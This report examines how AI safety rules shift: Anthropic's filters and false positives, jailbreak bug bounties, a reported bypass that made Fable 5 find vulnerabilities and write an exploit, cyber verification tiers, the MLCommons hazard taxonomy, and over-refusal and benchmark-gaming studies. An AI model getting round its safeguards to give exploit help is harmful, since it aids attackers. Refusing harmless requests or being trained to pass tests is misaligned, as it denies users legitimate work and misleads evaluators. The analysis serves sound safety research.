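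Part of the pressure was commercial. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) also reports Anthropic's account that it had begun cautiously in June and meant to improve. The notice about safeguards being broad "right now" fits that account. Anthropic would probably have loosened the safeguards somewhat without the complaints, which may have mainly affected how soon it did so.

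Anthropic admits that some false alarms will remain, because it sets the filter to also block low-risk questions just outside the forbidden area. It calls this a safety margin. Anthropic has reason to widen the margin when testers find a gap, and to narrow it when the filter blocks a harmless question about caterpillars. The margin also depends on how capable the model is. In September 2026, Anthropic chose a wider margin for cybersecurity in Fable 5.1 because the new model had become better in that area.

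Claude's own training also causes needless refusals, in addition to those caused by the filters. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on an earlier system card, reports that Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless test requests, compared with 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. Chemical weapons was one of three subjects that accounted for most of these refusals. The commentary adds that users can often talk Claude out of such a mistake. Users can't reason with a filter, although a longer explanation may happen to change the score.

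### The tester as a kind of person

At the end of 2022, most elements of Hacking's framework were still missing for people who attacked chatbots. They had no agreed name, and no institutions dealt with them.

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who tried to make language models misbehave, in the first weeks after ChatGPT's release, and asked what they called the activity. Six said prompt engineering, four said red teaming and only two said jailbreaking. The interviewees gave at least 18 other answers, including "scrying" and "spellcasting". They included professors, students, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. They learned from one another on Twitter, Slack and Discord, and were careful not to take credit for other people's prompts.

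The researchers chose the name "LLM red teaming" (a large language model, or LLM, is the kind of system behind a chatbot). They defined it by five features: people do it to find a model's limits, without malice, by hand, as a team effort, and with the mindset of an alchemist who mixes things to see what happens. One interviewee described the aim as making a model do something its creators did not want.

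The second feature, the lack of malice, comes partly from how Inie and colleagues chose their interviewees. They approached people who discussed their attacks openly, and their definition of red teaming includes open sharing. Anyone who wanted a weapon would have kept quiet and so would fall outside the definition. The study is therefore a good guide to the people who test Anthropic's filters, but not to the people the filters are meant to stop.

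By 2025 testers had an institution too. Applicants to the HackerOne programme had to show experience, available time and ethical judgement. Anthropic counted them as active once they had sent 15 queries and the filters had blocked them three times. After the public challenge it thanked the winners by name and called them "jailbreakers", a word that hardly any of the 28 had chosen two years before. It later moved testers from one bounty to an invitation-only programme for the filters on Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

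Pay also shapes what testers do. They look for universal jailbreaks because those earn the most, and in the 2025 bounty they could stop at half the detail and still get paid. A prize for the first person to finish gives testers a reason to keep a discovery secret for a while, which doesn't fit well with the sharing that Inie and colleagues observed. However, nobody seems to have followed the original 28, so it's unclear whether the same people changed or the money attracted different people.

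This kind of secrecy may even weaken feedback among the general public, because it leaves them fewer jailbreaks to copy. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* aims, among other things, to provide a central, legitimate channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already public. If testers report their discoveries to Anthropic first, the company can repair the filter before a template spreads.

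### Did the forbidden subject move?

The first link is well supported. Testers reacted to the filters, and not only for money, since 13,960 people tried the public challenge and Anthropic announced no prize until its third day. But they had all been invited to attack the filters, so their reactions are weaker evidence than those of users who met a filter by accident. Fable's ordinary users also reacted, by complaining and threatening to leave.

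The second link requires a change in what people ask. Testers did change their own prompts. On a sample of these, even a model with no safety training gave harmful answers only 16% of the time. Sharma and colleagues think this is because the testers had altered their questions so much to get past the filters that the meaning had changed. But these prompts were written for a test, and the published results compare one filter with another, not public traffic from one year to the next. The blocked biology questions, such as "What is protein?", did not change when the filter began allowing them.

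This is the best-documented case so far of the third link. Cunningham and colleagues state that testers found weaknesses, explain where the weaknesses came from, and describe a new design aimed at them, though the later stages of the redesign were mainly about cost. There is therefore a full loop among testers, but it is small, because Anthropic hired the people who reacted and revised the filter in response, rather than the written rules. The August revision for ordinary users did change the written rules, but the second link is missing in that case.

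None of this changed the ban on helping people make chemical or biological weapons. The chemical part of the ban is stable largely because of physical facts. A nerve agent is just as poisonous under a harmless name, so a tester who disguises a request doesn't change what the answer would enable. Anthropic also took its list of substances from a treaty, and chatbot users have no say in what governments put on the treaty's schedules.

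These facts only partly determine the boundary, which also has to specify how much help is too much. Toxicity doesn't determine how general an explanation must be before it is harmless, or how much a model adds to what a person could find in a library. Anthropic's answer to the second question depends on the model. It restricted Fable because it judged that Fable could give a malicious user significant help that is hard to get elsewhere. A virology question that Fable's filter blocks now goes to Claude Opus 5, which may answer it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Fable. The boundary will probably move whenever a new model comes out, whether or not any user reacts.

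The biological category is also less firmly defined than the chemical one. The chemical list names substances, while the remaining biological restrictions on Fable are described as fields of work, and a virologist may use the same method to develop a vaccine or to make a virus more dangerous. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, calls the August change a loosening, whereas Anthropic calls it a reduction in false positives. Both descriptions are fair, since the rule now lets more questions through. Anthropic's wording implies that those questions were never part of the forbidden subject. That is plainly right for questions about caterpillars, but for questions closer to virology it depends on where experts choose to draw the line.

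## Cybersecurity rules that depend on who is asking

Repairing a weakness in a program and exploiting it both start with finding it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", where the answer could be used for either purpose. Much professional security work has the same ambiguity. Penetration testers break into a client's systems, with permission, to show where the defences fail. Malware analysts take hostile software apart, and an attacker could use their findings to write more of it.

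Judging the output instead of the intent helps less here than it did with the lost email account, where the provider's official recovery steps were enough for the owner and useless to an intruder. A penetration tester may need a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw), not just a general explanation, to convince a client that the flaw is serious, and the same exploit would be just as useful to a criminal. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began to let security professionals apply for looser rules by proving who they were. A user can change a stated purpose by rewording the request, but not a verified identity.

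### OpenAI's move to vetted accounts

OpenAI started its scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, on 5 February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity, the level below "Critical" in its framework for deciding how much protection a model needs. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the "High" level, but could not rule it out. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for developers, explains that automated monitors sent risky-looking requests to an older model, GPT-5.2, and that users could regain access to the newer one by verifying their identity. OpenAI hoped that very few people would need to do so, and planned to check single requests instead of whole accounts in most cases.

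The account nevertheless became more important. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion of trusted access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Access would depend on "who is using these systems and how they're being used". People who could show that they worked in security could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less often.

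By August many defenders were getting frequent refusals from the leading companies' models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI then divided access under its Daybreak programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general models with looser filters, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each combination of model and access responded to advanced requests, such as getting round a login or chaining several exploits together:

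| Model | Access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Ordinary | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue removed the separate filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model still refused almost everything in this test, so nearly all of these refusals must come from the model's own training. The test is weak evidence of how much Blue helps with everyday defence, because OpenAI chose requests from the dangerous end of the range. It also measured only whether the model would answer, not how good its answers were.

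GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was the first model OpenAI rated Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model can, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The general public got a restricted version, which refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests with jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a small group of testers got the advanced features at first, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported. Users with Blue were to follow.

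That second step has happened only in part. According to OpenAI's help page for Daybreak, Blue users get fewer refusals from Astra only if their organisation is approved for Red. Individuals can't apply for Red, so a freelance tester has no ordinary way to get the less restricted Astra, however good her credentials. OpenAI also applies a stricter boundary than usual to accounts it judges to be higher risk, so two people can now make the same request to the same model and get different answers.

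### Fable, Mythos and the June suspension

Anthropic made a similar distinction by releasing one model under two names. Mythos 5 is Fable 5 without the cybersecurity filters, and at first only vetted partners could use it, mainly companies that defend important software. At the launch on 9 June, Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of Fable sessions fell back to another model, then Claude Opus 4.8. Security workers would presumably see this far more often. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that Fable had passed his routine incident response and basic forensics work to the fallback model.

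Anthropic had to withdraw Fable three days after releasing it. Amazon researchers had found prompts that got around the safeguards, and Fable then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government put export controls on both models. The order was itself a rule about who was asking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that it required the company to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone.

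Anthropic's tests suggested that the bypass had revealed very little. Several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company still trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

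Anthropic has since made vetting more systematic. Before October, its programme for verified professionals had a single level of access and covered only some Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated on 6 October 2026, adds recent Mythos models and describes three tiers:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
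| Red Team Access | Authorised break-ins, writing exploits | Organisations | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | None |

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access in collaboration with the US government. Some acts, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, are forbidden in every tier, as is any request that states a malicious purpose. For a large class of other requests, the answer depends on the user's status.

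### One request, two routes

Suppose a programmer who maintains a clinic's booking system pastes part of it into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, in February 2026 and types "find vulnerabilities in my code". She has not verified her identity. A monitor checks the conversation for signs of an attack, and if it finds none, GPT-5.3-Codex answers. OpenAI expected nearly all traffic to pass this check.

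If the monitor flags the request, GPT-5.2 answers instead, and the programmer should see a notice. She may still get a useful review, but from a less capable model. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), repeated flags can lead OpenAI to send everything she asks to the older model until she resolves them through Trusted Access or the restriction lapses. Flags from an afternoon of debugging could therefore change how the system treats her later, unrelated questions.

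If she verifies her identity, the same request goes straight to GPT-5.3-Codex. The model should still refuse if she asks it to steal a colleague's password. On Fable 5, her original request would count as ambiguous because Anthropic's filters are meant to catch searches for vulnerabilities even when the purpose may be defensive. Opus 4.8 would then answer her, while a Mythos partner would get an answer from the stronger model.

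None of these checks establishes that the code is hers. OpenAI defines cyber abuse partly by malicious intent and lack of authorisation, and a passport doesn't show either. A qualified tester can exceed what her client has allowed, and an honest amateur may have no qualifications. Identity is still a proxy for harm, as wording was, but it is harder to fake. It also gives the company a known person to hold responsible afterwards.

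Verification also changes who is left under the ordinary rules. Imagine 1,000 people who ask for a working exploit, 20 of whom are attackers. Suppose that 60% of the defenders get verified and that 5% of the attackers manage it too (all these figures are invented):

| | Defenders | Attackers | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 980 | 20 | 2.0% |
| Verified | 588 | 1 | 0.2% |
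| Unverified | 392 | 19 | 4.6% |

People are asking for the same things, but an unverified request is now more than twice as likely as before to come from an attacker. A developer might reasonably respond by tightening the ordinary rule, which would give the remaining defenders more reason to get verified and make the unverified group even riskier. A rule based only on wording wouldn't create a looping effect in this way. The effect depends on defenders being much more likely than attackers to pass verification, and neither company has published the figures needed to check this.

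### The verified defender as a kind of person

A verified defender has a status that lasts from one conversation to the next, unlike the woman who typed "it's my own shed". The status has a name and published conditions, and staff can withdraw it. OpenAI had no such status before February 2026. It fits Hacking's account much more closely than a category of requests does, because it applies directly to a person who can know about it.

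People know about Anthropic's programme, and some value their access enough to advertise it. ArmorCode, a security company, publicised its access in August 2026. Its chief product officer told SecurityBrief US that the company's teams could now reason about attacks as deeply as an adversary would. Anthropic warns that reviews for Red Team Access are taking longer than two weeks because of high demand.

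Applicants can also learn from the published conditions how to qualify. A small testing firm without official accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and supply a recent client reference, test report or statement of work. A firm with only one certified tester can train a second and apply again, since Anthropic accepts new applications seven days after a rejection. If the training makes the firm better at its job, this is the stabilising feedback that Laimann describes, in which people come to fit the description. If the firm collects certificates only to qualify, the criterion becomes less informative.

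Some conditions have already required people to change what they do. OpenAI gave existing individual users until 1 October to set up a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. Anthropic requires organisations to replace their API keys, the passwords that software uses to reach the model, at least every seven days. Both requirements change professional practice, but they affect how people log in rather than how they test software.

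One user describes a more awkward adjustment in *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. The user had held verified status since April, but their work email address did not qualify for the new security setting. They opened a personal account at the suggestion of OpenAI's support staff, and the identity check there failed. This is a single unconfirmed report, but it shows how someone can lose verified status because of the account it is attached to, even if their job stays the same.

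There is less sign here that people come to understand themselves differently, as Hacking's patients did. A penetration tester already had that job before OpenAI checked her passport. The higher-risk label fits Hacking's account less well than the verified status does, because nobody applies for the label and a user may not know it exists. She may get a hint from an OpenAI notice that her conversations have "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk". She could then change her questions, open a new account or prove who she is, but only proving who she is would help OpenAI classify her correctly.

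### Exclusion, false claims and working habits

Both companies admit to excluding people by mistake. In *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, an earlier version of its guidance, Anthropic expected to reject some eligible applicants and offered an appeal form. OpenAI removed Daybreak Blue from some individual accounts after correcting a fault in its verification process. It apologised and told those affected to reapply, but did not guarantee that they would regain access. It does not explain whether the fault had let in people who should have failed verification.

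In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, another forum thread, a user describes passing the checks, using the tools for a day and then losing them without explanation. A second user reports the same problem. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it, so an applicant turned down in error may never learn what to correct. OpenAI also deliberately excludes people under 18 and people in some regions from Daybreak, however skilled or honest they are.

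A mistake can also affect a user's colleagues. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that suspicious activity by one person can cause a whole organisation to lose access temporarily, unless the organisation gives each user a separate identifier. Neither company reports how many legitimate applicants it has rejected or how many users it has wrongly restricted, so outsiders cannot calculate an error rate.

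There is no comparable evidence of false claims. Neither company's guidance describes an attacker who obtained verified status with a forged document, a borrowed identity or an invented employer. This is only weakly reassuring, because a successful impostor would look like any other verified user, and a company that caught one might prefer not to publicise it.

The evidence that working habits have changed more widely is mostly testimonials. In OpenAI's August announcement, the chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps says GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to do tasks that earlier models had failed at for weeks. OpenAI chose this customer's comment for its own publicity. No one appears to have measured whether the schemes have led security workers to get certificates, change employers or switch to other tools.

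### Growing capability as the rival cause

The first link of the three-link test has good support, since people apply for the status, complain about refusals and rearrange their accounts to meet the conditions. No one has published measurements of the second link, a change in what falls under the category. A useful study would compare unverified users' requests before and after a scheme began, or check whether the mix of applicants shifted once a company published its conditions.

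On the third link, both companies mostly attribute their revisions to the models becoming more capable, rather than to users' reactions. OpenAI introduced Trusted Access with its first model treated as High, and limited Astra because it was the first rated Critical. In its April announcement, OpenAI stated the principle that defences should grow with capability. Anthropic likewise wrote that models of the Mythos class had reached a threshold where they present significant risks. The timing supports this explanation, because the new rules arrived with each model or before it. Users' reactions to that model therefore cannot have caused them, although experience with earlier models may have played a part.

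Capability explains why the rules became stricter, but not why the companies began to distinguish between people. OpenAI could have applied the same strict rule to everyone, as most content categories do, but it said it didn't because restrictions had "historically created friction for good-faith work". OpenAI says the rise in completed requests from 57.3% to 95.0% between its two specialised models was partly a response to researchers who kept getting refusals. As with the caterpillar questions, though, users influenced the rule by complaining about it, and OpenAI doesn't suggest that they changed their requests.

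A newer model doesn't always make more needless refusals. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the company's newest safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity.

The case of Fable 5 in June helps separate the two causes, because the rule changed while the model stayed the same. Anthropic withdrew the model and restored it with a new filter aimed at a technique that people had used to get round the old one. New capability can't explain that change. But those people were a single team of researchers, and Anthropic considered the gap minor and acted under a government order that had taken its product off the market. The new filter also enforced an existing boundary, since Fable was already supposed to block the behaviour. The case resembles the small loop among Anthropic's paid testers more than a change among ordinary users.

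There would be evidence of a larger loop if, for instance, applicants began collecting whichever certificates were easiest to get and the company then removed those certificates from its list because they no longer identified competent testers. Anthropic does plan to tighten the conditions for Defense Access on 15 December 2026, when organisations will need phishing-resistant login methods and will no longer be able to use long-lived API keys. But it gives no reason for the change, and the new conditions concern how well an account is protected, not whether its owner is really a defender.

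## Shared hazard lists and the tests built on them

The companies in the earlier cases could rewrite their categories whenever they liked. A list that many companies share is meant to stay fixed, because buyers and regulators use it to compare models. If the categories change between one year's test and the next, nobody can tell whether the models have improved. Revising a shared list therefore needs a better reason than revising a company's private rules.

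The best-documented shared hazard list is the taxonomy published by MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics that began with speed tests for AI systems. MLCommons also publishes a benchmark, a standard set of test prompts with a method for grading the responses.

### From 13 categories to 12

Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set out the first version that April in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*. They prioritized harms that are illegal almost everywhere or that pose an especially high risk to society or individuals, and arrived at 13 categories, seven of which had tests. The version was a trial, and MLCommons warned people not to judge real models by it.

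AILuminate v1.0, the first version intended for real use, followed in December 2024. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes 12 categories, all with tests. The table lists the main differences. Where MLCommons gave no reason, the last column is an inference from the two sets of definitions.

| Subject | Version 0.5 | AILuminate v1.0 | Stated reason | Type of reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
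| Tests | Seven of 13 categories | All 12 categories | Planned expansion | Coverage |
| Elections | Separate category, no test | Merged into specialised advice | None | Ease of labelling (inferred) |
| Unintentional self-harm | Outside the self-harm category | Partly under specialised advice | To settle overlaps between categories | Ease of labelling |
| Hate | Includes violence against protected groups | Demeaning or dehumanising content; hate crimes moved to the crime categories | None | Ease of labelling (inferred) |
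| Violent crimes | Violence against people | Adds violence against animals | None | Coverage (inferred) |
| Non-violent crimes | Cybercrime not listed | Lists cybercrime | None | Coverage (inferred) |
| Sex-related crimes | Lists prostitution | Does not list it | None | Law (inferred) |
| Sexual content, specialised advice | Ordinary categories | "Contextual" categories that a developer can switch off | Harmless in some products and harmful in others | Differences between products |

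Some of these changes may be smaller than they look, since both versions give their lists of crimes as examples. Prostitution is legal in a number of countries, which would explain why it was dropped from a list meant for every country. Otherwise, law influenced the first list more than the later changes to it. For instance, Vidgen and colleagues based their idea of a protected group partly on discrimination law.

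The elections category changed the most. Version 0.5 gave election misinformation as an example of a serious risk to society. Under version 1.0, an answer about voting violates the standard if it gives advice without a disclaimer or a suggestion to check elsewhere, and the people labelling responses must ignore whether the advice appears to be true. An answer with the wrong polling time therefore passes if it includes a disclaimer, and the correct time fails without one. A disclaimer is much easier to check than a fact about a local election, and it may lead some voters to look the fact up, but the criterion is now far from the concern about misinformation that first justified the category.

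The table does not list changes in users' behaviour as a reason, although Vidgen and colleagues had expected to make frequent updates partly because of "the constant evolution of how people interact with AI systems". Such changes affected the test prompts instead. The prompts in v0.5 represented only unsophisticated users who would not try a jailbreak. In v1.0, about half the prompts are written as if by people who know a little about safety rules and offer a misleading context, such as a claim to be an AI safety researcher. MLCommons later added a separate jailbreak benchmark, which it plans to update regularly with new attack techniques. Users' behaviour is therefore a stated reason for revising the tests, but the hazard definitions stay the same.

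The categories have been stable since v1.0. Version 1.1 added French in February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025), and the safety test now also covers Chinese. MLCommons's overview, *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, still lists 12 hazard categories and reports that MLCommons had benchmarked 109 models by 2026. But less than two years is a short time to judge stability, and there are already proposals for change. Psychiatrists at Stanford have developed a way to grade self-harm responses by how suicidal the user seems, because ordinary labellers may miss dangerous answers. MLCommons intends to use it in a future release.

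### Meta's copy of the list

Llama Guard is a filter model from Meta that labels a prompt or response safe or unsafe and names any category it violates. AIwire's *MLCommons Announces AI Safety v0.5 Proof of Concept* (2024) reports that MLCommons adapted it to the new taxonomy and used it to grade responses in version 0.5.

Meta built the MLCommons taxonomy into Llama Guard. Llama Guard 2, released in April 2024, covered 11 of the 13 categories. Llama Guard 3, released that July, covered all 13 and added one of Meta's own, for abuse of tools that run code. By the time Meta released Llama Guard 4 in April 2025, MLCommons had merged elections into specialised advice, but Meta kept elections as a separate category. Two products that both use "the MLCommons hazards" can therefore have different categories. A developer that trains a filter on a list has some reason not to change the list, because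 each change may mean relabelling examples and retraining the filter.

### How far the lists agree

Vidgen and colleagues compared their taxonomy with 17 others and found similar categories in them. They still wrote new prompts, partly because existing test sets defined similar categories differently. So developers and researchers seem to agree fairly well on names such as "hate" and "self-harm" but less well on what falls under them.

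AIR 2024 shows how much detail those names leave open. Its compilers went through eight government regulations from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI companies, and extracted every risk they could find. They ended up with 314 specific categories, which they grouped into 45 broader ones, then 16, then four. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *AIR-BENCH 2024*, used the 45 to check three earlier benchmarks:

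| Benchmark | Source of its categories | Share of the 45 covered |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Four company policies and research on misuse | 12 |
| HEx-PHI | Policies of OpenAI and Meta | 23 |
| SALAD-Bench | Eight existing benchmarks, with labels partly from OpenAI's and Meta's policies | 32 |

Twenty-one of the 45 categories appeared in at most one of the three. All three left out automated decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, although regulators in all three jurisdictions mention them. The MLCommons taxonomy has no obvious place for them either.

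The figure of 314 doesn't measure disagreement, because AIR 2024 combines everything on any of the lists and so gets longer with each new document even if the documents mostly agree. A missing category also doesn't prove that a benchmark's designers rejected it. HarmBench, for example, concentrates on catastrophic risks. But two groups that both started from company policies covered 12 and 23 of the same 45 categories, so the companies' prohibitions are evidently not a single list that anyone could copy.

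Zeng and colleagues also wrote 5,694 prompts to test the 314 categories. In 2024, Claude 3 Sonnet refused 89% of them and DBRX Instruct, an open model from Databricks, refused 15%. A refusal scored 1, detailed help scored 0, and an ambiguous or evasive response scored 0.5. The published refusal rate counted only the 1s, so a safe completion could score worse than a flat refusal without being more dangerous.

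### Training towards the test

A published test gives developers a target. Suppose a model gives hazardous answers to 3% of the published prompts. The developer writes good refusals for the prompts it failed, trains the model on them and runs the test again. The failure rate is now close to zero, but the new score doesn't show whether the model learned to recognise the hazard or only to refuse prompts with that wording.

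Version 0.5 would have been especially easy to learn in this way, because MLCommons generated its 43,090 prompts by putting 725 short phrases, such as "make a bomb", into templates. A model could have done very well by refusing anything that contained one of those phrases, though it would also have refused a historian who used the same phrase.

AILuminate doesn't penalise over-refusal, since it counts only hazardous responses. In *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, MLCommons accepts that a system could pass without producing anything useful, but considers such a system an outlier. Vidgen and colleagues had harmless prompts that could have tested for over-refusal, but not the resources to assess the responses.

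Other researchers built tests for over-refusal. XSTest (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, along with 200 harmful ones for contrast. In its first results, Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the harmless prompts outright. OR-Bench (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) expanded the idea to 80,000 prompts by having a language model rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones that still sound suspicious. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts generally refused more of the harmless ones too. A developer that trained only towards a test like AILuminate could thus raise its model's grade while making the model refuse more harmless requests.

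*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a public comparison of 24 models at Stanford, included XSTest as one of its five tests. The team started the comparison because developers each reported a different handful of tests. But developers can also train towards an over-refusal test such as XSTest. Its prompts have been public since 2023, so a low refusal rate on them in 2026 shows little about how a model treats an ordinary question that sounds alarming. More recent figures often come from private tests, as Anthropic's did for Claude Opus 4.5. A private test is harder for others to train towards, but outsiders can't use it to compare Claude with another company's model.

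It is hard to establish how much developers train towards safety tests. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds tests, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed ones. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes the company's answer, a set of 600 dual-use chemistry questions that it keeps out of circulation. Fenkell has a commercial interest in new tests, however, and MLCommons sees little long-term incentive for companies to cheat. MLCommons tested 39 models, and none did as well under jailbreak attack as on the ordinary safety test. Overfitting would produce that gap, but models would also do worse if jailbreaks were simply harder to resist, which they are.

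The AILuminate grades also contain a small feedback mechanism of their own. Apart from the top grade, which requires a violation rate of at most 0.1%, each grade depends on the ratio

*S*\* = *S*(model) / *S*(reference),

where *S* is the percentage of responses that violate the standard. The reference is the worse of the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 earns "Good", and a ratio of 3 or more earns "Poor". Suppose a model violates the standard in 2.4% of its responses and the reference does so in 2%. The ratio is 1.2, and the model is "Good". If developers of small open models then train theirs until the reference violates the standard only 0.8% of the time, the ratio for the unchanged model rises to 3, and its grade falls to "Poor".

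Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve and want expectations to rise with it. Developers' reactions to the test could therefore change what counts as good, which resembles a loop with developers in place of users. This would not change the hazard definitions, though, and small models may well become safer for reasons unrelated to AILuminate.

### Why some prompts stay secret

MLCommons published every prompt in version 0.5 but hides half of those in AILuminate. Each language has 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 official ones, drawn at random from the same pool. Developers can use the practice set to find problems, but only the official set counts towards a published grade. Because the two sets are alike, a model that does much better on the practice prompts than on the official ones has probably trained on the practice set. MLCommons also holds prompts in reserve, which it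 can rotate into the official set to look for the same kind of gap.

Keeping test prompts secret guards against accidents as well as cheating. Developers train models on huge amounts of web text, which can accidentally include published prompts. The jailbreak benchmark is also kept secret because attackers could use a list of attacks that work.

MLCommons also keeps its grading system, which combines several AI models, secret. A developer with a copy could use it to block every answer from its own chatbot that the system would mark down. The chatbot would then get a perfect score, even in cases where the grader was wrong. Developers could have done this with version 0.5, because its grader was Llama Guard, which anyone could download.

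Keeping the prompts secret makes the grades harder to trust. A developer that receives a poor official grade cannot see which responses failed, and outside researchers cannot check whether the prompts are fair. The secrecy is also imperfect, because to test a model that runs only on a company's own servers, MLCommons has to send the prompts there and rely on the company not to record them for training.

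MLCommons also has rules against gaming. Developers may not study the topics within a category and train a model to refuse only those topics, and a violation can lead to a permanent ban. Enforcement depends partly on developers' own declarations. The rule is also hard to apply because MLCommons offers one version of its practice test specifically for aligning models with the benchmark. Developers are meant to train a model to handle weapons questions better, but they may not train it to refuse only the kinds of weapons questions on the test, and outsiders may find it hard to tell the two apart.

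### Policies supplied at the time of use

A developer can also do without a fixed list. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models with no built-in list of forbidden content. A website operator writes a policy in ordinary language and sends it to the model with the text to be judged. The model reasons about how the policy applies and returns a verdict with an explanation.

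A forum for hobby locksmiths might moderate messages with a model that takes the forum's written policy as input. The policy allows instructions for practice locks but forbids help with other people's doors. If some users start calling a neighbour's front door a "practice lock", the moderators can add that a lock fitted to a building never counts as practice, and the model will apply the new rule to the next message. A filter trained from a written list, like Anthropic's for chemical weapons, would need retraining first.

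gpt-oss-safeguard differs from Llama Guard in degree, because Llama Guard also receives its categories as text that an operator can edit. But Meta trained Llama Guard on particular definitions, so it may apply unfamiliar ones less reliably. OpenAI acknowledged, however, that a filter trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that reasoning about every message takes more time and computing power.

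A policy supplied at the time of use makes the third link of the three-link test much easier to complete, because the people who notice a change in behaviour can revise the rule the same day. It also makes it harder for outsiders to tell that a loop has been completed. MLCommons numbers each version and ties every official grade to one, but the locksmiths' moderators could change their policy every week without telling anyone. Two forums that both report blocking 2% of messages may be enforcing quite different rules.

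## When repeated revision settles and when it does not

After a few weekly changes, the moderators of the locksmiths' forum might arrive at a rule they no longer need to change, or they might keep rewriting it for as long as the forum exists. Computer scientists have two kinds of formal model that help distinguish these outcomes. Strategic classification starts from what each person gains and loses by changing the information a classifier receives. Performative prediction leaves out people's motives and describes how the data as a whole shift when a rule changes.

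### Rewording when it pays

Students whose parents own many books tend to do well at school, so a school could use the number of books at home to choose applicants. Once parents know this, they can buy books that nobody reads. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant.

Jury publishes a classifier *f* that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each input. Contestant knows *f* and can change an input *x* into another input *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). Moving from −1 to +1 is worth 2, so Contestant changes a rejected input only if some *y* that *f* accepts costs less than 2. Jury succeeds when its verdict on the changed input matches the original input's true label, because a change such as buying books doesn't make a child a better student.

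Jury moves first, so it can allow for the reaction. Suppose a lock filter blocks any question that scores *t* or more, and users will reword a question to get an answer if they need to lower its score by less than 0.2. The developer wants to block every question whose original wording scores at least 0.7. A threshold of 0.7 fails because users can reword questions that started as high as 0.89 to score below it. A threshold of 0.5 works because users won't lower the score of a question that started at 0.7 or above by enough to get it through. Questions that started between 0.5 and 0.7 can still get through if users reword them.

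This is easy to calculate because the cost depends on a single score. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for a wider class of "separable" costs, which depend on one number for the old input and another for the new one. For arbitrary costs, they prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to finding a rule that is only a local optimum. These proofs concern the worst cases, so a developer may still find a decent threshold, but a long series of small improvements isn't guaranteed to reach even a local optimum quickly.

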